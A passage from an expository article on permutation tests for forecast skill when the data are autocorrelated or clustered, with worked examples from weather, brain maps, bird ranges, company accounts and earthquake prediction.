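Hamill and Juras recommend analysing each climate separately. If the analyst needs a single number, they can calculate each island's skill score against its own base rate and average the scores, weighted by the number of cases. Two islands with equal numbers of cases and skill scores of 0 and 1 would have a combined score of 0.5. To get the corresponding p-value, the analyst shuffles within each island.

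The statistician William Cochran wrote in 1954 that contingency tables can legitimately be combined only if the event is equally probable in all of them. He proposed a test for whether tables can be combined, but it assumes that the cases are independent. Forecasts for neighbouring places often go wrong together, so weather data seldom meet that assumption.

### How many independent pairs there are

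Autocorrelation leaves the average shuffled correlation at zero but makes the spread too small. The size of the error follows from a short calculation.

Suppose the predictions and observations have no link to each other, and both have mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation is then approximately the average of the products PₜOₜ, where t is the time. Because the two series are independent, its variance is

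(1/n²) Σₛ Σₜ (average of PₛPₜ) × (average of OₛOₜ)

Let a be the correlation between successive predictions and b the correlation between successive observations. In the simplest kind of autocorrelated series, each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise. Values k steps apart then have correlations of aᵏ and bᵏ, so each term in the double sum is (ab)ᵏ. Every time has one partner at distance 0 and, away from the ends of the series, two at each greater distance. For a long series this gives

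variance of r ≈ (1/n)(1 + 2ab + 2(ab)² + …) = (1/n) × (1 + ab)/(1 − ab)

Independent pairs would give a variance of about 1/n. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent pairs that would give the same variance as the real series:

n_eff = n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

If the lag-one autocorrelations a and b are both 0.9, then ab is 0.81 and 100 pairs are equivalent to about 10 independent pairs. The correlation between two such series, if they are unrelated, has a standard deviation of about 0.31. Shuffling destroys the autocorrelation, so the shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of only 0.10. A one-sided 5% test therefore counts any correlation above about 0.165 as significant, and the unrelated series exceed that threshold about 30% of the time.

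| a | b | 100 pairs count as | False positives in a 5% shuffle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 100 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 34 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 30% |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | 264 | 0.4% |

In the top row, only one series is autocorrelated, and the shuffle test works because the other is still exchangeable. In the bottom row, the observations zigzag while the predictions drift, so chance agreement is rarer than in the shuffled data and the test is too strict. Two series that both zigzag have a positive ab, so they cause as many false positives as two that both drift.

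Collecting more data doesn't lower the false-positive rate. With 10,000 pairs instead of 100, both standard deviations fall by a factor of 10, so the rate stays at 30%. This is why the Tarawera River model passed the shuffle test so easily on four years of daily flow.

For a quick check, the analyst can replace n − 1 with n_eff in the normal approximation. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.3 from 100 pairs is 3.0 standard deviations above zero (p ≈ 0.001). If a and b are both 0.9, this falls to 0.97 standard deviations (p ≈ 0.17).

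The same reasoning works for groups. Suppose each group has m cases, and any two cases in a group have a correlation of c in the observations. If the predictions are the same throughout each group, n cases count as n/(1 + (m − 1)c) independent cases. Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, studied the accounts of 2,901 American companies over 31 quarters, or 89,931 company-quarters. They estimated that these are worth between 3,645 and 58,452 independent observations, depending on the item in the accounts. The formula gives almost exactly the same range with m = 31 and their values of c, which run from 0.018 to 0.795.

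An effective sample size is accurate only if the estimates of a and b are, and these tend to be too low in short series. Jonnalagedda and colleagues use a standard approximation for the shortfall, (1 + 3a)/n. With 100 values and a true autocorrelation of 0.9, the typical estimate is about 0.86, which would give an effective sample size of 15 instead of 10. As a and b approach 1, the series become random walks, which wander without returning to any average. The formula then gives an effective sample size close to zero and is no longer usable.

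### Block shuffles

The analyst can leave the observations unchanged and randomise the predictions in a way that keeps their autocorrelation, instead of correcting the p-value with a formula. The randomised series is called a *surrogate*.

The simplest method is to shuffle blocks of consecutive values:

1. Cut the predictions into blocks of equal length.
2. Put the blocks in random order, leaving the order inside each block alone.
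3. Compute the fit statistic against the unchanged observations, and repeat.

Reordering the blocks keeps every predicted value and the autocorrelation within blocks, but breaks the autocorrelation where blocks join. Longer blocks have fewer joins but also fewer possible orders. The table shows this trade-off for series with a = b = 0.9. The false-positive rates are approximations for long series with many blocks.

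| Block length | False positives in a 5% test | Orders of the blocks with 100 values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (free shuffle) | 30% | more than 10¹⁵⁷ |
| 5 | 15% | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10 | 10% | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 7% | 120 |
| 50 | 6% | 2 |

Blocks of 20 are long enough to bring the error rate close to 5%, but 100 values make only five blocks. Blocks of 50 are useless because the p-value can't fall below 1/2. An analyst with a strongly autocorrelated series therefore needs several hundred values before a block shuffle works well.

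Natural blocks are better than arbitrary ones. With eight years of daily temperatures, for example, you can cut the series at each New Year and shuffle whole years, which gives 40,320 orders. Each 14 July forecast is then compared with a 14 July observation, usually from a different year, so the shuffle also preserves the seasonal cycle. This works if the years are exchangeable, which they aren't if the climate is warming steadily. The joins between years have little effect because there is only one per year.

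### Circular shifts

A *circular shift* slides the list of predictions along the observations by some number of steps. Predictions that pass the end move to the beginning. Shifting 5, 7, 8, 6, 4 by two steps gives 6, 4, 5, 7, 8.

A shift keeps all the values and their order, except at the join where the original end meets the original beginning. It can preserve bursts, sudden drops and other features that a single autocorrelation figure doesn't describe. The shifts form a group, since shifting by two and then by three is the same as shifting by five. The test is exact if the series is stationary, meaning its behaviour doesn't change over time, and if the join is no different from any other pair of neighbours. Real series meet the second condition only approximately.

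A list of 100 predictions has 100 possible circular shifts, including the original position, so the p-value can't fall below 0.01. Drawing 10,000 random shifts doesn't lower this limit. Trends are a problem because a rising series drops suddenly where its end joins its start, and shifting it pairs its high values with the low observations from the early years. Seasonal series have to move by whole years, otherwise the null model compares summer forecasts with winter observations and makes even a simple seasonal average look skilful.

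Short shifts reduce the test's power when the model has real skill and the weather changes slowly, because moving the forecasts by one day leaves much of that skill intact and the shifted scores stay high. Some analysts leave the short shifts out, but this breaks the group condition. When an unskilled model gets a high score by luck, the scores at short shifts are usually high too, so leaving them out makes the p-value too small. The effect is minor when the excluded shifts are few compared with the length of the series.

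### Phase randomisation

Any series of numbers can be written as an average plus a sum of waves of different frequencies. For an odd number of values, n, the formula is

Pₜ = P̄ + Σₖ Aₖ cos(2πkt/n + φₖ)

where k runs from 1 to (n − 1)/2, Aₖ is the height of the wave that completes k cycles over the record, and φₖ is its phase, which determines where its peaks fall. *Phase randomisation* moves the peaks but keeps the heights:

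1. Use a Fourier transform, which most numerical software includes, to find the height and phase of every wave.
2. Replace each phase with a random angle between 0° and 360°.
3. Add up the waves to make a new series, and compare it with the observations.

The method preserves the autocorrelation because the covariance between values d steps apart, with the end of the series joined to the beginning, is

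Σₖ (Aₖ²/2) cos(2πkd/n)

Phase randomisation keeps the amplitude of each frequency in the series but randomises the phases. It also preserves the mean and variance. Unlike with circular shifts, the analyst can generate as many different surrogates as they want, so the p-value can be very small.

The surrogates lose most other features of the series. Adding many waves with random phases tends to produce values that follow a bell curve, so a surrogate for daily rainfall would contain negative values and hardly any completely dry days. The analyst can replace each surrogate value with the original value of the same rank, which restores the dry days but slightly changes the autocorrelation. Some programs alternate between correcting the values and correcting the autocorrelation until both nearly match the original series.

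Phase randomisation also shifts the seasonal cycle like any other wave, so midsummer conditions can end up in November. The analyst has to remove the seasonal averages first. They also have to remove any trend, because the method assumes that the end of the series joins smoothly to its beginning.

### Weighting the orderings

Another option is to keep the ordinary shuffle but weight each ordering by how likely it would be if the null hypothesis were true (Roach and Valdar, 2018, *Permutation Tests of Non-Exchangeable Null Models*). The p-value is the total weight of the orderings that score at least as well as the original, divided by the total weight of all orderings.

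If three predictions, 1, 2 and 3, match the observations perfectly, a free shuffle gives p = 1/6. But if the predictions come from a normally distributed series with mean 2, variance 2/3 and an autocorrelation of 0.5, the gradually changing orderings 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 are each about 3.5 times as likely as any of the other four. Weighting the orderings by their likelihood gives a p-value of 3.5/(3.5 + 3.5 + 4), or 0.32. The perfect score is less surprising under this weighting because steady rises are common in such a series.

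Roach and Valdar prove that the test is exact when the assumed probabilities are right, and they bound the error when the probabilities are slightly wrong. But the analyst has to specify a full probability model for the series, and avoiding such a model is one of the main reasons to use a shuffle.

### Why preserving more usually raises the p-value

Stricter null models tend to give larger p-values. Ferkingstad, Holden and Sandve (2015), in *Monte Carlo Null Models for Genomic Data*, call this the *null complexity principle*. Their argument uses the same double sum as the effective sample size. If neighbouring values are positively correlated, a null model that preserves the correlation adds positive terms to the variance of its scores. The scores spread more widely, so more of them reach the score of the model being tested.

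They tested the principle on MitF, a protein that attaches to DNA and regulates genes, by checking whether its binding sites lie inside genes more often than expected by chance. One null model scattered the sites at random within each section of a chromosome. The other shuffled the gaps between neighbouring sites, which preserves their tendency to cluster. After correction for multiple testing, random scattering gave a significant result in 9 of 73 sections, and shuffling the gaps gave none. In one section, switching from scattering to shuffling raised the p-value from below 0.0005 to 0.1.

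Ferkingstad and colleagues also simulated data with no real link, because a larger p-value isn't necessarily more accurate. They generated clustered points and, separately, random segments to represent genes. Scattering the points at random gave a significant result in 17 to 19 of 100 data sets, even after correction for multiple testing, while shuffling the gaps between points gave none. They then compared the real MitF sites with simulated genes in the 14 sections that had at least ten sites. Random scattering gave false positives in 4 of these sections, and shuffling the gaps gave none.

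The researchers also tested whether a wider set of proteins binds preferentially in regions called strong enhancers, which help to activate genes. With all the proteins combined, the p-value was below 0.00001 under both the stricter null model and the less strict one.

The principle has exceptions, and they illustrate one with a coin. Someone has tossed it many more than 100 times, and the question is whether there were too many heads in the first 100 tosses. One null model shuffles single tosses, while the other shuffles pairs of consecutive tosses to preserve any link between them. If heads tend to follow heads, shuffling pairs gives a larger p-value. If heads tend to follow tails, it gives a smaller one. For example, suppose that half of all the tosses were heads and that there were 58 heads in the first 100:

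| Correlation within pairs | p-value, single tosses shuffled | p-value, pairs shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| −0.5 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

With a negative correlation, an extra head usually comes with a tail, so 58 heads are less likely by chance. Ferkingstad and colleagues found positive correlation far more common in the genomic data they examined, and the same is probably true of most weather and economic series.

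*Monte Carlo null models in ecology* (Ferkingstad, Holden and Sandve, 2013), an earlier note by the same researchers, has an exception with a different cause. They looked at which of 17 finch species live on which of 19 islands. The fit statistic was the checkerboard score, which is high when species tend to avoid each other. The observed score was 3.8, and they ran 10,000 shuffles under each of three null models.

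| What the shuffle preserves | Average score | Range | p-value for a score as high as 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of records | 6.8 | 4.5–7.9 | 1 |
| Number of islands for each species | 2.9 | 1.6–4.0 | 0.0004 |
| Also the number of species on each island | 2.7 | 2.3–3.6 | 0.0001 |

Here the p-value falls as the shuffle preserves more of the data's structure. The note gives a p-value of zero for the free shuffle, but that is the p-value for an unusually low score. The variance argument assumes that all the null models have the same average score. The free shuffle's average is much higher because it does not preserve the number of islands each species lives on. One species lives on 12 islands and another on 17, while most live on only one or two.

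Ferkingstad and colleagues prefer the middle row, because the free shuffle doesn't account for how common each species is and the strictest one allows too little change. That seems reasonable, although they argue from facts about finches rather than from statistics. No general rule can separate background features from those that are part of the effect under test.

### Eight null models for one set of company data

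Preserving autocorrelation is not always enough, as Jonnalagedda and colleagues found with their data on American companies. They wanted to know whether company accounts can be used to identify which items each corporate action directly affects. Experts had labelled 222 action-item pairs as direct and 429 as not direct. A simple statistical test scored each pair by comparing companies that took the action with those that didn't. The fit statistic was the probability that a direct pair scored higher than a non-direct pair for the same action. The test achieved 0.658, where guessing would give 0.5.

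They compared this with eight null models, running each 400 times. Shuffling the experts' labels gave an average of 0.501, as did a block shuffle that reassigned actions between companies. Circular shifts, which kept each action with the same company but moved it to another quarter, gave averages of up to 0.556. The model's lead over chance was therefore 0.157 when measured against either shuffle, but 0.102 against the circular shift with the highest average.

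The shifts scored higher because a company's history of actions can partly predict the labels even when the dates are wrong. The accounts of companies that take an action tend to change more in certain items than those of other companies, and the experts had labelled some of the same items as direct more often. The block shuffle removes this advantage by moving actions between companies, so the advantage contributes to the model's lead over the block shuffle.

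Short shifts were a problem here as well. The test measured changes over the four quarters after an action, so with a shift of one quarter it still captured most of the real effect, and the score was between 0.627 and 0.675. The score fell to between 0.480 and 0.507 only with shifts of five to eight quarters. The researchers therefore used shifts of at least five quarters as their main null model, which gave a lead of 0.120.

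No run of any null model reached 0.658, so the p-value was at most 0.0025 every time. The choice of null model mattered more for comparing methods. Longitudinal LiNGAM, which tries to infer causes from data, scored 0.700, higher than the simple test, but it still scored 0.643 when the researchers ran it on shifted data. Its lead over chance was therefore only 0.057, less than half that of the simple test.

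### Maps

Autocorrelation does more damage on a map, where every point has neighbours in two dimensions. Take a square grid in which the correlation falls by a factor of 0.9 with each step north, south, east or west. The sum that gave the effective sample size now runs in both directions, so the correction factor is squared:

n_eff = n × ((1 − ab)/(1 + ab))²

A map with 100 × 100 points then counts as only about 110 independent points. If two such maps are unrelated, a free-shuffle test at the 5% level gives a significant result about 43% of the time.

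Neuroscientists often face this problem when they compare two maps of the brain's surface. *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps* gives an example in which one map shows how cortical thickness differs between patients and healthy people, and the other shows the distribution of a chemical receptor. Neighbouring regions resemble each other for biological reasons and because imaging software smooths the data. According to *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation*, the resemblance typically extends over tens of millimetres.

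The *spin test* is the spatial equivalent of a circular shift:

1. Project the folded surface of the brain onto a sphere.
2. Rotate one of the maps by a random angle.
3. Give each location the rotated value that now lies nearest to it, and compute the correlation with the other map.

Rotation keeps the whole pattern, including local features such as a sharp boundary. But the projection distorts some distances, and each half of the brain has an area without cortex, where it joins the other half. Rotation moves this gap over locations that have data, so the analyst has to discard the affected locations or fill in their values.

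*Moran spectral randomisation* resembles phase randomisation. It breaks the map into broad and fine spatial patterns, then randomises how they combine while keeping the contribution of each scale. It needs only a table of which locations are close together, so the locations don't have to lie on a sphere. Another method shuffles the values without regard to location, then smooths and rescales the map until pairs of values a given distance apart differ by as much as they did originally. Both methods assume the autocorrelation is much the same everywhere, so they can fail on a map that is smooth in one region and patchy in another.

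*Assortative mixing in micro-architecturally annotated brain connectomes* used all three methods. The researchers preferred spin tests for human brains because these tend to be more conservative, but used Moran randomisation for animal brains because no spherical projection was available. They also repeated the analysis with the other methods, a sensible check because even good surrogates are imperfect. *Comparing spatial null models for brain maps* (Markello and Misic, 2021) tested ten published methods on simulated maps. Methods that ignored autocorrelation produced the most false positives, but those that preserved it still produced too many.

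### Climate and the ranges of European birds

Ecologists have disagreed about how much spatial structure a null model should preserve. A *climate envelope model*, which many researchers use to predict how a warming climate will affect wildlife, estimates the conditions a species can tolerate from the places where it lives. In 2008 Colin Beale and colleagues tested these models on 100 European bird species. ENN's *Pushing the modelling envelope* reported that they created 99 artificial ranges for each species, with the same spatial structure as the real range but no reference to climate.

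For most species, the real range did not fit the climate significantly better than the artificial ones. Beale told ENN that people were overconfident about such projections and that the models needed to include more biology.

Miguel Araújo and colleagues disagreed in a reply the following year, *Reopening the climate envelope reveals macroscale associations with climate in European birds*.

How much of the autocorrelation in birds' ranges a null model should preserve depends on what causes it. Warren, Kass and Economo point out in *Randomization analyses in niche and distribution modeling* that some causes have nothing to do with climate. For example, birds may not have spread to every suitable place, and observers may have searched some areas more thoroughly than others. A null model should preserve autocorrelation from these causes. But a range can also be compact because the area with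 a suitable climate is compact. A null model that preserves all the autocorrelation then keeps part of the climate effect it is supposed to remove.

Beale's test is still valid, because if climate had no influence on where a species lives, its real range would be no more likely than an artificial one to fit the climate unusually well. But the test loses power, because climate varies smoothly across Europe and a continental map may therefore contain very few independent areas. With an effective sample size of 10, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.52 to be significant at the 5% level, so a species that depends on climate could still fail the test.

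Many studies make the opposite mistake of comparing a model with points scattered at random across the map, which have no autocorrelation. Warren and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Osborne and others in which many results were significant against random points but not against points with realistic spatial structure. Range size can also correlate strongly with the variety of climates a species occupies, whatever limits the range, because a large range usually covers more kinds of climate than a small one. In *Spatial Autocorrelation Can Generate Stronger Correlations between Range Size and Climatic Niches*, Boucher-Lalonde and Currie (2016) examined 3,277 bird and 1,659 mammal species and concluded that this effect can be stronger than the biological one.

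Beale's results therefore support the conclusion that, for most of these birds, a good fit to a single map was not evidence that climate matters. They don't show that climate is irrelevant. Changes over time provide a different test, because a model has to predict where a species will appear or disappear, not just where it already lives. *Local colonisations and extinctions of European birds are poorly explained* (Howard, Marjakangas and colleagues, 2023), which Beale co-authored, found that changes in the suitability of the climate explained these events poorly. This is another reason for caution about the models' predictions, but it doesn't settle the argument with Araújo, because birds may take decades to respond to a change in climate.

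## Whether to randomise the predictions or the events

For a plain list of pairs, shuffling the observations gives the same p-value as shuffling the predictions, because every reordering of one list has a matching reordering of the other that produces the same pairs.

The choice matters when forecasts depend on earlier events. A forecaster who checks today's weather before predicting tomorrow's would have made different forecasts if the weather had been different. An analyst who randomises the weather must therefore decide whether to keep the original forecasts or recompute them.

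### A forecast of no change

Suppose half of all days are wet, and each day has an 80% chance of being like the day before. A forecaster always predicts that tomorrow will be like today, and is right on 80 days out of 100. The analyst can shuffle the days, which breaks up the wet and dry spells, or simulate new weather with the same 80% chance, which produces similar spells. Either way, the analyst can keep the original forecasts or apply the forecaster's rule to the shuffled or simulated days.

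| Random weather | Forecasts | Average number right | Standard deviation | p-value of 80 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled days | kept | 50 | 5 | below 0.000001 |
| Shuffled days | recomputed | 50 | 5 | below 0.000001 |
| Simulated spells | kept | 50 | 7 | below 0.001 |
| Simulated spells | recomputed | 80 | 4 | 0.56 |

The forecaster's record looks ordinary only in the last row, where both changes apply and the forecasts respond to spells in the random weather.

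The small p-values are valid evidence of a link between forecasts and weather. But the link exists because weather persists, and anyone can exploit that by forecasting that the current weather will continue.

### An earthquake rule that beats chance

Earthquakes are an extreme case because they cluster. Large ones nearly always have aftershocks, and some follow smaller foreshocks. Seismologists often state a prediction as an *alarm*, which specifies an area, a period and a minimum magnitude.

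Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, used a deliberately simple rule to show that a common test of such predictions is misleading. After every earthquake above a threshold magnitude anywhere in the world, the rule predicts another at least as large within 21 days and 50 km. An earthquake counts as a success only if no larger one struck within 50 km in the previous 21 days, so a main shock's aftershocks do not count.

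They applied the rule to a global earthquake catalogue and held the resulting alarms fixed. They kept each earthquake's location and magnitude but shuffled the occurrence times among the earthquakes, counting the successes after each of 1,000 shuffles.

| Period | Threshold magnitude | Earthquakes | Successes | Most successes in any permutation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 5.5 | 445 | 30 | 28 | < 0.001 |
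| 2004 | 5.8 | 207 | 7 | 10 | 0.041 |
| 2000–2004 | 5.5 | 2,013 | 85 | 48 | < 0.001 |
| 2000–2004 | 5.8 | 996 | 29 | 19 | < 0.001 |

In the five-year test at magnitude 5.5, the rule predicted 85 of 2,013 earthquakes, and no permutation had more than 48 successes. By the usual standard, this is very strong evidence for the rule, even though the rule uses no geology and missed about 96% of the earthquakes.

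The rule did so well because permuting the times scatters each cluster over the whole five years. A foreshock and its main shock may be days apart in the real catalogue, but after a permutation they are more than a year and a half apart on average. The permuted catalogues therefore contain hardly any clusters for the rule to exploit. The small p-value shows only that earthquake times aren't exchangeable, which seismologists already knew.

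Luen and Stark also object to holding the alarms fixed, since different earthquakes would have set off different alarms. That is true, but recomputing the alarms for each permutation would not have solved the problem. With fixed alarms, a permuted earthquake can fall within the alarm it set off at its original time, which is impossible in reality. Each alarm lasts 21 days out of 1,827, so this adds roughly 20 successes to a typical permutation. Recomputing the alarms would remove those successes and make the rule's 85 look even better. The random earthquakes would also need to cluster, as with the weather.

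### The automatic alarm

Luen and Stark recommend leaving the recorded earthquakes as they are and comparing the prediction method with an automatic alarm rule like their own. They prefer this to modelling earthquakes because large ones are too rare to show which model is right. The method's alarms and the rule's alarms should cover the same share of space and time, because a permanent alarm everywhere would predict every earthquake. If the method doesn't then predict more earthquakes than the rule, it has little value.

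An automatic alarm has only one score, so it doesn't provide a reference distribution. Stark had earlier used a randomised version that does. After each earthquake above the threshold, the analyst tosses a biased coin and raises an alarm only if it lands heads. The analyst can choose the bias so that the rule raises about as many alarms as the method being tested, repeat this thousands of times, and calculate a p-value. The predictions in this null are drawn at random, but they depend on the earthquakes.

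Random predictions that don't react to earthquakes are much easier to beat. Luen and Stark call a comparison with alarms that use no seismic information a "straw-man comparison". Shuffling a method's own alarms among dates has a similar fault, because it separates the alarms from the earthquake clusters, as permuting the earthquakes does. Luen and Stark's simple rule would pass that test too. Randomising the predictions instead of the events therefore solves the problem only if the random predictions also exploit clustering.

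### Random alarms for China

Luen and Stark describe a 2001 study by Shi, Liu and Zhang that did randomise the predictions. It evaluated official Chinese forecasts of earthquakes of magnitude 5 and above for 1990–1998. The researchers divided the region into 3,743 cells, and each year every cell either had an alarm or didn't. Their fit statistic was

R = (share of cells with earthquakes that had an alarm) − (share of cells without earthquakes that had an alarm)

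They removed likely aftershocks from the catalogue, then compared the forecasts with three kinds of random alarm:

| How the random alarms are chosen | Number of alarms | Location of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Draw cells with equal probability | same as in the forecasts | anywhere |
| Toss a separate biased coin for each cell | varies | more often where past earthquakes were frequent |
| Draw cells with unequal probabilities | same as in the forecasts | more often where past earthquakes were frequent |

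The average R of random alarms depends heavily on where they are placed. Suppose a region has 1,000 cells, 100 of them in an active zone. In a given year, 20 cells have earthquakes, 16 of them in the zone. Fifty alarms placed at random across the whole region have an average R of zero. If 40 of the 50 are instead placed at random within the active zone and the other 10 at random elsewhere, the average is 0.28. Someone with only an old earthquake map would therefore easily beat alarms placed at random across the region.

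The unequal draw seems the best of the three, because it accounts for the map and keeps the number of alarms fixed. But Luen and Stark point out that the random alarms don't depend on earthquakes during the study period. So the comparison is fair only if removing the aftershocks also removed the clustering.

### The dispute over the Greek predictions

In the 1980s Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomicos were predicting earthquakes in Greece from electrical signals, with a method named VAN after their initials. Researchers disputed for years whether the predictions beat chance, and *Geophysical Research Letters* published many of their arguments in 1996.

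Kagan (1996), in *VAN earthquake predictions*, tested 28 predictions from 1987–1989. Seven earthquakes in the Greek catalogue matched them under the rules VAN's proponents had recently proposed. He then ran a million randomisations of the earthquake times, keeping the locations and magnitudes.

He kept the locations because pooling regions with different earthquake rates can hide real success. Suppose five alarms in five separate regions all succeed, and each covers a tenth of the study period. Four regions had one earthquake each, and the fifth had 21. With the regions pooled, chance would give 2.5 successes on average, and five or more would occur 11% of the time. Calculating the chance for each region separately gives a probability below 1 in 10,000 that all five alarms would succeed by chance.

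Kagan's results depended heavily on how he treated clustering:

| Predictions tested | Earthquakes included | Successes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAN | all in the Greek catalogue | 7 | 0.036 |
| VAN | all in a US catalogue | 6 | 0.12 |
| VAN, without closely repeated predictions | Greek catalogue, few related shocks removed | 6 | 0.033 |
| VAN, without closely repeated predictions | Greek catalogue, more related shocks removed | 3 | 0.35 |
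| Automatic alarm | all in the Greek catalogue | 7 | 0.004 |

The automatic alarm in the last row was issued after each of the 46 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in the Greek catalogue. It matched VAN's seven successes and had a much smaller p-value, without using any electrical measurements. This shows that VAN's p-value of 0.036 is poor evidence that the electrical signals predict earthquakes. It doesn't show that the automatic alarm would predict future earthquakes equally well, because Kagan adjusted two of its settings after seeing the data. He also noted that VAN's rules had at least six adjustable features, and that its proponents had revised them retrospectively.

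Varotsos and Lazaridou (1996), in *Reply to "VAN earthquake predictions"*, objected that Kagan had left out several successful predictions and chosen an arbitrary magnitude cutoff. They maintained that the result remained significant after they removed related shocks. Aceves, Park and Strauss (1996), in *Statistical evaluation of the VAN Method using the historic earthquake catalog*, also found evidence for VAN. They found that 67.9% of the predictions succeeded, against an average of 37.2% when they sampled the earthquake catalogue at random (p ≤ 0.0006).

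A success rate of 67.9% would mean 19 successes out of 28 predictions, whereas the seven earthquakes in Kagan's count matched only five predictions. The null model can't explain this gap, because the gap is in the score of the actual predictions. Kagan and Jackson (1996), in *Statistical tests of VAN earthquake predictions*, identified the definition of a success as one of the main issues in the debate. Jackson (1996), in *Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Standards Applied to the VAN Method*, argued that nobody had yet stated VAN as a testable hypothesis.

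Clustered aftershocks in the catalogue can also make a method that ignores them look worse than it is, just as they favour an automatic alarm. An earlier test by Mulargia and Gasperini often gave significance levels of 0.999, meaning that VAN did much worse than chance. Riedel (1996), in *Statistical Tests for Evaluating Earthquake Prediction Methods*, suspected that many of the earthquakes in their test were aftershocks that VAN had not tried to predict.

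### Simulating earthquakes from stated probabilities

Jackson's *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction* (1996) argues for randomising the events, provided that they come from an explicit probability model. Seismologists had given a 95% probability to an earthquake at Parkfield, California, between 1983 and 1993, but the predicted earthquake did not occur. Even a success would have been weak evidence, because the historical rate of one every 22 years gives a 37% chance of at least one in ten years. The analyst needs a model of the earthquakes to find this out.

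Jackson asks forecasters to state a probability pᵢ for each combination of place, period and magnitude range. To simulate a catalogue, the analyst draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each combination and records an earthquake if the number is below pᵢ. The scores of many simulated catalogues form the reference distribution for the real catalogue's score.

The fit statistic can be the number of combinations with an earthquake, which Jackson calls the *N test*. His *L test* uses the log-likelihood,

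L = Σ [cᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

where cᵢ is 1 if an earthquake occurred and 0 if not. In both tests the forecast itself can serve as the null hypothesis, as in a classical goodness-of-fit test, so a small p-value is evidence against it. The *R test* compares the forecast with a rival model by subtracting the rival's L from the forecast's. The analyst simulates catalogues from each model in turn, and it is possible for both models to fail.

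These tests use every stated probability, so a forecaster who says 90% has to be right more often than one who says 10%. They also don't require anyone to choose a probability threshold for raising an alarm, which Jackson regards as a policy decision.

Jackson agrees that a fair null hypothesis has to include clustering, though in 1996 he knew of no model ready to use. His disagreement with Luen and Stark is therefore mainly about whether seismologists can write a good enough model of earthquakes. Luen and Stark's doubts seem justified for magnitude 8 earthquakes in one region. They are weaker for moderate earthquakes, which happen often enough to test a model within a decade.

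### Next-day forecasts for California

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international group of researchers, has run such a test. Between 2007 and 2018, its 27 models produced 51,625 next-day forecasts for California. Each forecast began at midnight and used only earlier earthquakes (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025, *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*). The testing centre ran the models without their developers' involvement.

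This design largely solves the problem of forecasts that react to events. A daily test simulates only the next 24 hours and keeps the forecast and all earlier earthquakes fixed. At the following midnight, the model makes a new forecast from the earthquakes that actually occurred.

In *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026) divided California into 7,682 cells to test the forecast locations. For every day with an earthquake of magnitude 3.95 or more, they simulated 10,000 catalogues with the same number of active cells as the real one. A forecast failed on a given day if no more than 5% of the simulated catalogues had a lower log-likelihood than the real one. They then checked whether the real catalogue's rank among the simulations was evenly spread over all such days, as it should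 be for a correct model. Fifteen of the 21 models for this magnitude range passed.

Clustering matters again when the daily counts are added up. The standard number test assumes that counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and that different days are independent. Molchan (2011) points out in *On the Testing of Seismicity Models* that assuming independence contradicts the forecasts, because a clustering model's rate for one day depends on the earthquakes of the days before. Real totals therefore vary more than the Poisson distribution allows. Bayona and colleagues repeated the test with a negative binomial distribution, which can have a larger variance, and estimated that variance from historical earthquakes.

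| Model | Expected earthquakes | Observed | Poisson standard deviation | Poisson test | Negative binomial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEPJAVA | 254 | 246 | 16 | pass | pass |
| STEP | 398 | 332 | 20 | fail | pass |
| ETAS-SMOOTHING-V0 | 678 | 579 | 26 | fail | pass |

Only two of the 21 models passed the Poisson test, but 20 passed the negative binomial test. Bayona and colleagues call this a milestone. The larger variance is more realistic, but it also makes the test lenient. One model passed with a total about 44% off. Passing shows only that the total was compatible with the forecast, which may still be inaccurate.

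Some newer models simulate earthquakes instead of using a formula for the counts. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024), a benchmark for neural-network forecasts, describes tests in which each model simulates many possible earthquake sequences for the coming day. The analyst compares their counts, magnitudes, locations and times with those of the real earthquakes. Because the simulated earthquakes can set off further earthquakes, the reference distribution includes the clustering that the model predicts within the day.

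Bayona and colleagues also compared each model with one whose earthquake rates never change. In the first 17 months, STEP gained about 1.25 natural-log units per active cell over this benchmark, which means it gave those cells roughly 3.5 times the probability. Luen and Stark's objection applies here, because the benchmark accounts for where earthquakes usually occur but not for their clustering in time, so a model can gain a lot just by forecasting aftershocks.

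Aftershocks seem to account for much of the models' skill. All the available forecasts were too low on the days when four major sequences began, but over 80% of the models matched the daily counts in the two weeks after three of them. Comparing one clustering model with another is therefore a harder and more informative test. In *Evaluation of 10 Years of UCERF3-ETAS Next-day Forecasts*, Serafini, Werner and colleagues (2025) made this comparison retrospectively and found that a model the US Geological Survey runs after notable earthquakes in California outperformed all the models in the CSEP database in most periods.

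## Models fitted to or selected on the same observations

A model tuned on the same observations used to test it needs to be refitted to each randomised data set, because fitting creates some of the agreement between model and observations. A similar problem arises when the analyst tries many models and reports the best.

### How much agreement fitting creates

On its own training data, a linear regression has a coefficient of efficiency equal to its squared correlation, and analysts call both R². With q useless predictors and n cases, the average R² over all shuffles of the outcomes is

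average R² = q/(n − 1)

The deviations of n observations from their mean can vary in only n − 1 independent directions, because they must add up to zero. A regression with q predictors fits the variation in q of those directions. If the predictors are unrelated to the outcome, each direction contains an equal share of the variation on average, so five such predictors and 20 cases give an average R² of 5/19, or 0.26.

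The last column of the table gives the share of useless regressions that would pass a one-sided 5% test if the analyst shuffled only the finished predictions. The figures are for 20 outcomes drawn from a normal distribution.

| Useless predictors | Average R² | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 27% |
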